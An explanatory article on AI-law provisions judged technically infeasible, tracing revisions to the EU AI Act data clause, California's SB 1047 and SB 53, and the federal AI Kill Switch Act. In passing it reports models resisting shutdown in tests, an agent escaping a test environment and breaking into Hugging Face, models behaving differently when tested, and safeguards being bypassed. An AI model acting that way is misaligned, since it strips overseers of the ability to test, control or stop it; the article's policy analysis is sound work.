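# Technically infeasible provisions in proposed AI laws and how they were revised

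## What it means for a legal requirement to be technically infeasible

A legal requirement is technically infeasible if those bound by it could not meet it with any method available when it is due to apply. Several proposed AI laws have contained such requirements, and legislators rewrote many of them before they took effect. For example, Article 10 of the European Union's draft AI Act, published as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), required data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In January 2022 the French government, which was then chairing talks among the member states, circulated a revision and explained in an accompanying note that such data can never be completely free of errors. Statewatch (2022), a civil liberties group, made the revision public. The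 final law requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible" (European Commission, *Article 10*). This phrase is a feasibility qualifier, which limits a duty to what people can actually do.

The date in the definition matters. Legislators often write rules years before they apply, and somebody may find a method in the meantime, so a duty that nobody could meet on the day of the vote is not necessarily infeasible. (Some laws count on this and deliberately demand more than current technology can do; lawyers call them technology-forcing rules.)

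A developer can satisfy nearly any condition on releasing an AI system by not releasing it. If that counted as compliance, hardly any such condition would be infeasible. A better test is whether a developer could meet the requirement and still carry on the activity that legislators meant to allow. If no developer could, the requirement amounts to a ban, which the legislators may not have intended.

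### Models, weights and compute

Most of the disputed provisions concern AI models. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, with some code to run them. In training, software feeds the model large amounts of text or images and gradually adjusts the numbers until its predictions improve. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, nobody can look up in the file why it gave a particular answer. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering a question about chemistry. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

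Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor how customers use the model and can change or withdraw it. Others publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", which means anyone can copy, run and change it. People usually change a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning complicates any law that depends on testing a model once. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a model may lack a dangerous capability when an official tests it and acquire that capability later through fine-tuning, better instructions or a connection to other software.

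Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Several AI bills set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law applies. A typical threshold is 10^26 operations, about 120 times the figure for Llama 2. Legislators like compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it may not be a good measure of how dangerous a model is.

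### Five kinds of infeasibility

People use "technically infeasible" for at least five different situations.

- The duty is impossible in principle. No risk score can be fair by every common definition of fairness when the groups it covers differ.
- Nobody has a method yet. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, list as an open problem how to verify a supplier's claims about training data without access to the data.
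- A method exists but is unreliable. Developers can place a watermark, a pattern that software can detect, in generated text, but Guha and colleagues describe its reliability as heavily disputed.
- Some developers can comply and others cannot. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, while a company that has published the weights has no way to switch off other people's copies.
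- Developers may be able to comply, but there is no agreed way to measure whether they have. Researchers have no standard method for quantifying "catastrophic risk", so a developer cannot show that a model is below a legal limit on it.

The fairness case is worth working through, because no later invention could repair it. Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 will; in another group of 100, only 20 will. Let the software be equally good for both groups in two respects: it flags 80% of the people who go on to reoffend, and 80% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so 10 of the 50 people who would not have reoffended (20%) get a false flag. In the second group it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, and the rate of false flags is 4 in 80, or 5%. In general,

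false-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v the share of flags that are correct, and s the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. If v and s are the same for two groups and p differs, the false-flag rates must differ too, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly. Guha and colleagues cite a proof of the same kind for risk scores. A statute that demanded equality on all three measures would be asking for something that arithmetic rules out.

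The other four kinds of infeasibility can change with time. Researchers may invent the missing method or improve the unreliable one, and a standards body may agree on a measure. The position of open-weight developers is harder to change, because a better off-switch in next year's model would not affect existing copies of this year's model.

A duty that is merely expensive is not technically infeasible. Marino and Lane collect estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and could reach €400,000 for some types of system. A small company might well leave the market over sums like these, but a company that pays them has complied. Cost makes a duty infeasible only at the extreme. Guha and colleagues give the example of a duty to explain every prediction on a platform whose models make millions a day, and they treat a disclosure rule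 with extraordinary costs as a ban in practice. Marino and Lane go further and hold that no amount of manual work could keep large, constantly changing AI systems compliant, but they offer this as a premise in their case for a new field of automated compliance and did not measure it.

A rule can be objectionable and still be technically feasible. Online platforms have long resisted publishing how their content-moderation algorithms work, arguing that users would learn to get around them. That may be a good reason not to pass such a rule, but the platforms could already comply with it. Opponents of a bill have an incentive to describe a burden as an impossibility. To tell the two apart, legislators need to find out whether anyone, on any budget, has a method that works.

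### Technical and institutional feasibility

Guha and colleagues, eleven lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, wrote their article to make feasibility central to the debate over AI regulation. They define technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus technical and engineering solutions" for carrying out a proposal. Requiring consensus makes this a demanding test, since a working method would fail if half the field rejected it.

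In their account, a proposal can fail because the technology does not exist, because experts interpret the goal in conflicting ways, or because the available methods require giving up something else of value. A requirement that every AI system explain its predictions faces all three problems. Existing methods do not work well on modern models, researchers disagree about which method to use, and a developer who switches to a more explainable model may lose accuracy. The loss of accuracy seems a weaker obstacle than the other two, because a developer can accept it and still comply. It makes the requirement infeasible only if the law also sets a minimum level of accuracy.

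They define institutional feasibility as the government's capacity to develop a rule and put it into effect. A duty can be technically feasible but not institutionally feasible if companies can easily carry it out but an understaffed agency has no realistic way to check that they have. Guha and colleagues apply both tests to four kinds of regulation.

Disclosure, which gives information to the public, came out as the simplest option for an agency to set up. But it works only if the information can be obtained, and a developer often cannot say in advance what harms a project will cause or how likely they are. Checking disclosures is also harder than requiring them. A 2020 executive order directed US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. One agency at first declined to classify its facial-recognition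 system as AI.

Registration sends information to the government, and officials have to know which models must register. Guha and colleagues found problems with every available criterion. Legislators care about dangerous capabilities, but there is no agreed way to measure them. Compute can be measured, but better algorithms let small models do what once required large ones. The filings could also overwhelm a regulator if even a small proportion of models had to register, since Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when the article was in preparation.

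A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an official approves it, so the official needs a standard to apply before release. Car regulators can base crash tests on common types of collision, but there is no comparable list of uses for a general-purpose model. Its developer may also update it every few weeks, so regulators would have to decide how large an update should require a new licence. Guha and colleagues do not rule out licensing for all AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices with AI in them by August 2024. But Guha and colleagues doubt that the same approach would suit frontier models, because those devices have narrow medical purposes.

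Auditing lacks both uniform standards and auditors whom the public can trust to be independent. New York City twice delayed enforcing a law on bias audits for hiring software because so many people sent comments and asked what the audit had to contain. Training also matters. In a study of health inspections, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

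The article concludes that AI regulation has its own "alignment problem", in which a rule either fails to reduce the harm that prompted it or conflicts with another goal. To address this, the short version for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), favours adverse event reports and third-party audits under government oversight, so that officials learn about the risks without drastically expanding their own capacity.

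Much of the evidence on institutions comes from other fields (food labels, drug trials, financial accounts), but it is reasonably good evidence about what understaffed agencies do. The technical half of the analysis is based on the models of 2023 and has become outdated faster. The consensus test also has a drawback, which Guha and colleagues' own history of fingerprinting illustrates. US government researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986. A legislature that waited for that degree of agreement about AI would wait through many generations of models. And because Guha and colleagues assess whole types of regulation, their findings do not settle whether a given clause is feasible. For example, a licensing bill may contain one duty that nobody can meet among nine that any competent company can.

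### How a text changes on its way to law

Whether anyone catches an infeasible clause depends partly on procedure. In California, a bill goes through committees and a vote in one house of the legislature, then the same steps in the other. Members can amend it along the way, and the legislature publishes each amended version, so a reader can find the date on which a phrase was removed. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Except for spending items, the governor cannot strike out a single clause, so a veto also rejects the workable parts of the bill. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, was amended repeatedly and then vetoed.

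In the EU, the Commission proposes a law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each settle on a revised version. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, this process took from 21 April 2021 to 13 June 2024, according to the dates in EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021).

Much of the redrafting happened inside the Council. Governments had until late October 2021 to comment on the Commission's wording in a form, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). Slovenia, which chaired the Council first, redrafted the first seven articles, and France redrafted the rest and presented a complete text in June 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022). Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares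 the position the Council approved that December with the amendments Parliament adopted in June 2023. Parliament's version of the data clause, as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts, called for data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", which would have regulated how developers checked the data rather than the state of the data itself. The final text used the Council's qualifier instead. The EU amended other parts of the same article in 2026.

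China and India have made their main rules on AI-generated content through regulators, without a legislative vote on the wording. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes draft measures, takes public comments for a few weeks, and later issues a final version. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology follows a similar process for rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Outsiders generally see only the draft and the final text, so when a requirement is dropped, they have to infer the reason from the comments that companies and other groups chose to publish.

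## Shutting down an AI model on demand

Several American bills have addressed whether AI developers can shut down their most powerful models in an emergency. A company can stop a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's computer. California's SB 1047 had this problem in 2024, and legislators rewrote its shutdown clause three times between February and August. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, avoids most of the problem by applying only to companies that offer a model as a service.

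### Stopping a model that the developer runs

The term "kill switch" comes from older industries. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) give the example, in *AI Kill Switches*, of refineries and chemical plants, where standardised safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. They consider possible switches at each layer of the AI "stack", which is everything a running model depends on, from the chips to the customer's account.

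A model that is still in training is the easiest to stop. Training runs on thousands of chips in one or a few data centres, and the software saves the weights at intervals so engineers can resume after a fault. An engineer who cancels the job loses only the work done since the last save. If the developer rents the chips, their owner can also stop the training by cutting off access. The saved weights stay on disk, though, so someone could still run the partly trained model.

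Once a model is in service, many copies of it run at the same time, computing replies to customers' requests. This is called inference. The developer stops it by shutting down the running copies and blocking new ones from starting. To stop every copy, the developer needs to know where they all are. A popular model may run in several data centres, some owned by cloud partners, and there may also be older versions, versions fine-tuned for particular customers and copies used by the company's own researchers. Some advanced models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so the shutdown mechanism should not depend on the model's cooperation.

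A developer can also leave the model running and cut off particular customers by closing their accounts or cancelling the keys their software uses to connect. This is less disruptive, but it works only if the developer can identify the customers an order covers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it suspended the models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models.

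A government order required Anthropic to cut off foreign users of a hosted frontier model. Anthropic could not remove them while keeping American users, so it had to shut the model down for everyone. The case is good evidence that a company can switch off a hosted frontier model when a government demands it, and it is also an example of a technically infeasible requirement.

### Copies on other people's machines

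A developer has less control once the weights are on a machine that someone else runs. A cloud company that hosts the model under contract can stop it when the developer asks. A business that has licensed the weights for its own servers can do the same, but the developer has to trust it to comply. The developer could supply software that runs the model only with permission from a central server. But a customer who has the weights in readable form can load them into other software.

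Someone who steals a model's weights has no contract with the developer and a strong reason to hide. A developer that publishes the weights does not know who has them, because people can share copies.

Published model weights do nothing until a separate program loads them and does the arithmetic, and the user chooses that program. If the developer puts a shutdown switch in the program, the user can take it out. If the developer trains the model to stop on a signal, the user can run the model offline, where no signal arrives, or fine-tune the behaviour away. No method available in late 2026 would reliably stop a user who wanted to keep a downloaded model running. A switch in the chips would be harder to remove and could in principle work on models with published weights, but it would not affect the chips without one that people already own.

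In the week that Fable and Mythos were suspended, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, under a permissive licence. Days later another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls these models comparable to Fable and Mythos and argues that an export control can at best buy time, because it works only on something that exists in one place. The article's figures are weaker evidence than its general argument. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Both models are American, so the results do not show how close the Chinese models had come, and the article does not claim that they had drawn level. Fable and Mythos could be suspended, but the developers of the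 Chinese models can no longer withdraw them, however capable they are.

### What stops working

Engineers design refineries to shut down into a safe state. A hosted model has no obvious equivalent, because other companies have built products on it. When the model is shut off, their software's requests return errors. A customer-service chatbot stops responding, but an agent halfway through paying a batch of invoices may leave only some of them paid, with no record that a person can easily follow.

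A company can prepare for a shutdown by keeping a second model ready, but the replacement will not behave identically. The company will have written and tested its instructions on the first model, and may have paid to fine-tune a version of it that would be shut down too. Falling back to an earlier version from the same developer is simpler, but it helps only if that version does not have the fault that led to the shutdown.

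Legislators came to recognise that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The version of SB 1047 that the legislature passed required developers to take this risk into account when they carried out a shutdown. The federal bill directs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider it when writing its rules, and to consider moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Neither text requires businesses that depend on a model to have a backup.

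### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. In that version, before a developer began training a covered model, it had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The duty lasted until the developer could certify that the model was not dangerous. The definition of "full shutdown" later changed.

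| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| Spring 2024 | The same, but on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed models |
| June 2024 | Any of: training; a covered model; all derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
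| As passed, August 2024 | All of: training; a covered model that a developer controls; all derivatives that a developer controls |

The problem with the February wording was the phrase "a person", which the bill defined as an individual, a company or practically any other non-governmental body. On a broad reading, a developer had to be able to stop every copy of its model that anyone held, including copies on home computers. The bill also defined "derivative model" to include modified copies and combinations of the model with other software, so the duty would have extended to other people's applications. Developers of open-weight models could not have shut down all of these copies and applications.

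"A person" could be read narrowly, as whoever had the duty to carry out the shutdown, or broadly, as anyone at all. The bill defined "developer" separately, and courts tend to assume that drafters who use a different word mean something different, which favours the broad reading. But every computer is in somebody's custody, so the phrase would have excluded almost nothing if it covered everyone. The definition also mentioned computers "remotely provided by agreement", which sounds like a developer's rented servers. The narrow reading fits the clause as a whole better, but a company deciding whether to publish a model worth $100 million could hardly rely on it.

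In the spring, legislators replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster", which suggests that the original phrase was meant to cover both groups. They also added an exception for models used under a licence that was neither granted case by case nor separately negotiated. Open-source licences fit this description because they offer everyone the same terms, but so do the standard terms that customers accept when they sign up for a hosted chatbot. Read literally, the exception might have let a developer leave its own commercial service running during a "full shutdown".

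The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret and in any case insufficient. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, reports this objection and sets out the committee's replacement. The committee wanted to let developers put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself, and to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. Its definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, so a developer had to be able to stop a copy that someone had downloaded only if the developer controlled that copy.

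The words "controlled by a developer" limited the duty to roughly what developers could do, because controlling a copy more or less means being able to stop it. But the clause no longer covered stolen or published copies, which a developer would have the most difficulty containing in an emergency. For those copies, the bill relied on the developer's earlier duties to protect the weights from theft and to assess the model's risks before releasing it.

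The committee's June amendments also widened the duty by removing an exemption for developers who could show that a model was not dangerous. Every developer of a covered model would now need to be able to shut it down, but only the copies under the developer's control. Operators of computing clusters would separately need to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train a covered model.

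The June version still had two problems. The phrase "a covered model" had no limit, so a determined critic could still argue that it included copies outside the developer's control. The definition also required stopping "any" of three listed things, so a developer might have claimed that halting a training run alone was a full shutdown. The version that the legislature passed in August fixed both problems but did not define control. This leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers a model that a customer runs on its own servers under a licence that lets the developer order the customer to stop.

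### The open-source objection

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, opposed the bill in an August 2024 article in *Fortune*, partly because it required a kill switch in every model above a certain size. She argued that programmers would be reluctant to build on a model if they feared it might be shut down or deleted, and that open-source development would suffer.

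Supporters of the bill replied that the kill switch requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in June that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, and a Brookings Institution analysis made essentially the same point about the amended text.

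The supporters were right about the wording of the clause. Li's concern had a basis in the February version, which fits her description if read broadly. Legislators had replaced that wording in the spring, though the exception they added was a poor attempt to rule out her reading. In June the committee had limited the duty to derivatives that a developer controlled, so a programmer who downloaded a model under that text had no reason to fear that its developer would have to turn it off.

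Part of the objection applies in a different form, because the June text still required developers to use reasonable safeguards to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. That might have led a cautious company not to publish its weights. The Chamber of Commerce had raised a similar concern about liability for uses that a developer could not control. This is a serious argument about who should be responsible for a modified model, but it would apply even if the bill contained no shutdown clause. Li's worry about losing access is more realistic for people who build on hosted models. Anthropic's customers found this out in June 2026, when a programmer with a downloaded copy could have kept working.

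### Disclosure instead of a duty in SB 53

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a provision that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. In its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the committee called this "a disclosure requirement only" and contrasted it with SB 1047.

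Any developer could have complied with this disclosure requirement, since a company that couldn't shut down its model would only have had to say so. But the disclosure might not have been very informative, because almost any company that runs a model on its own servers can truthfully say it can turn the model off. It would have been more useful to know how long a shutdown takes, whether the company has rehearsed one, and which copies of the model it would miss.

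The proposed requirement to disclose a shutdown capability is not in SB 53, the law Newsom signed in September 2025. The law does require large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers may discuss shutdown there, but the law does not require them to have a shutdown capability.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

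Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

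DHS would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme that starts with milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities. Moran said the issue needed "achievable policy", and these requirements do look achievable for a company that hosts its own model. The least certain requirement is suspending a "use pattern" that DHS has identified as risky. A company can search for a pattern in its customers' requests, but as with nationality in June, it may be unable to separate the targeted users from everyone else.

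The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these capabilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

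The bill does not deal with open-weight models directly. A company that only publishes weights seems to fall outside it, because it does not run a service. The bill is less clear about a company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $500 million from a hosted version. That company would have to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity". This probably means the copies that the company runs, but the text has no equivalent of "controlled by a developer", so someone could argue that a downloaded copy is still the company's technology. The ambiguity is much like the one in California's "a person", and the same few words would remove it. The bill leaves the matter to DHS, which would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions each year.

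Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent incidents, but it is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to either. In July an agent built on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the agent used a model OpenAI had not yet released. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left, and that the agent also used a GPT model.

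The other incident led to the export controls on Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A newly discovered weakness is not a covered incident under the bill, so DHS would apparently have had to wait until a covered incident occurred. The facts were also in dispute. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the government believed that the weakness enabled a cyber weapon, while Anthropic called it narrow and said that competing models had it too. There was no independent technical standard for deciding between them, and the bill would not create one.

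*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, *Lawfare*, 2026) makes the broader objection that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who decides but is weaker on the other two points. Its definition of loss of control covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm, so it might include a coding agent that deleted the wrong files. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should prevent the most extreme orders, but the bill does not specify whether an order applies to one version of a model or to every product built on it.

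Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that the mandate would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, had a built-in way for investigators to read messages. It failed after a researcher found a flaw in it. A shutdown mechanism could also attract attackers who wanted to turn off a widely used model. The comparison is imperfect, because the company would keep control of the switch under the bill. DHS would send the company an order, and the company would carry it out with controls that any hosted service needs for maintenance.

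The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch would cause a disaster. This seems most plausible where an essential service depends on a single model and has no backup. The bill's instruction to consider disruption to infrastructure only partly addresses this danger, because it applies when DHS writes the rules but is not repeated for the emergency power.

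In late November 2026 the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

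## Showing in advance that a model is not dangerous

Legislators have also tried to make developers show in advance that a model will not be dangerous, which is harder than complying with a shutdown order after something has gone wrong. California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024, set a standard that no developer could have met for a new frontier model. Legislators relaxed the standard in several rounds of amendments before the governor vetoed the bill. The two state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require developers to publish their own methods for judging the danger.

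### The positive safety determination

In the bill that the State of California published in February 2024, a developer had to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a reasonable margin for safety. A hazardous capability was one that would make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

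- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The definition included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. The developer had to certify its conclusion to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

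Developers cannot test a model before it exists. They can forecast fairly well how much lower a larger model's average prediction error will be, but they can't tell from that average whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack. The bill would still have let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a determination, or than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. This would have helped companies some way behind the leaders, but not a company about to train the most capable model in the world.

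A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model to see whether it could now make the determination. But the protocol had to identify in advance which tests and results would be enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, so the developer still faced the same standard.

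By April 2024 the bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination as compliant if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, such as one that ignored a weakness in testing that another developer had already found.

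The word "reasonably" meant that the bill did not require certainty, so developers of weak models could meet the standard. If a model cannot write a working program even after experts have fine-tuned it to do so, a developer can reasonably exclude the possibility that it will bring down a power grid. This argument works only when the model's abilities fall far short of what the harm requires. As models improve, that gap narrows, and the developer has to rely on tests that the model failed for reasons nobody fully understands.

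### What a clean test result proves

If testers get a model to produce a working design for a weapon, they have shown that it has the capability. If they try and fail, the model may lack the capability, or they may not have found the right instructions, tools or fine-tuning data. More testing makes it less likely that they missed something but cannot rule it out.

The statistics are discouraging even in an idealised case. Suppose a model fails (by giving dangerous help, for example) with a fixed probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

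(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the rate at which a model would pass all n trials 5% of the time. For large n, this is very close to 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A popular model might receive a billion requests, and at that rate it would fail 300,000 times. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but testers cannot tell which from this result. They would need about three billion trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses.

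Real use does not satisfy the assumptions behind this calculation. Test prompts tend to resemble each other. If 10,000 trials consist of 100 variations on each of 100 prompts, and the model treats all the variations of a prompt alike, testers have effectively run only 100 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

The 3-in-10,000 figure is not a reliable upper limit on the failure rate, because users' requests are not a random sample. Someone who wants dangerous help will keep rewording a request until one version works, and may then publish it. Anyone who copies that wording can routinely produce a failure that occurs only once in a million ordinary requests. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

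Fine-tuning made the developer's task harder. Under the version of SB 1047 that reached the Assembly in June 2024, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning below that threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. By those figures, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, someone could noticeably change GPT-4 with one 65-millionth as much data as OpenAI used to train it. A developer can't test the effect of every dataset that someone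 else might use to fine-tune its model.

### From excluding danger to taking care

In the spring, legislators replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it by providing "reasonable assurance" that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Most of the bill's other requirements did not apply to an exempt model. Providing reasonable assurance sounds a little more achievable than excluding a possibility, but developers still had to make the judgment before training.

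The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because a developer had to train the model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train it until it had decided whether it qualified. A developer without an exemption could still train under the bill's other requirements, so the Chamber overstated the problem when it concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether. But it was right that no developer at the frontier could honestly claim the exemption in advance.

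The Assembly committee agreed that it was confusing to assess a model "before it exists" and removed the exemption in June. It also had a reason unrelated to feasibility. The bill's premise was that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the committee saw little sense in exempting some of them completely. Under its amendments, every developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol before training and assess the model afterwards.

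The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" throughout the bill with the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. This change, which the committee described as a simplification, made the standard easier to meet. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent has a hazardous capability even if no one can access it, but its developer can reduce the risk of harm by blocking such requests, monitoring accounts and limiting access. The protocol still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

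Wiener amended both requirements in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care, the most common standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A developer that took such care could meet the standard even if its model later caused terrible harm.

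The other change was that developers no longer had to specify particular tests before training, because testing is iterative and it "might not be possible to specify tests upfront". Instead, they had to record the tests and results before deployment. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still required a general testing procedure before training. The later records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but developers had to make them only "as and when reasonably possible".

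The August amendments also narrowed the bill to cover only harm that a developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". As an example of harm no longer covered, Calvin described a criminal who modifies a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and allowed the state to seek civil penalties against developers only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

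One provision prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The provision did not mention care, so in principle a developer could investigate carefully, reach the wrong conclusion and break the rule. Careful investigation was not a defence in the text, although a court would probably have considered the quality of the investigation when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable.

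### Dean Ball's objections and the veto

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 from the start, argued in *SB 1047 is Amended*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the amended bill required developers to follow safety standards that "simply do not exist". He argued that because nobody could say in advance what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, developers would have to rely on state guidelines and unpredictable court decisions to learn what the law required.

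Ball's example was cyberattacks. The definition of critical harm mentioned a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure, and he noted that users could trick nearly any model of the time into doing that, depending on what counted as precise. But he left out the requirement that the attack result in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, so a model that only gave bad advice to a curious user would not have caused a critical harm.

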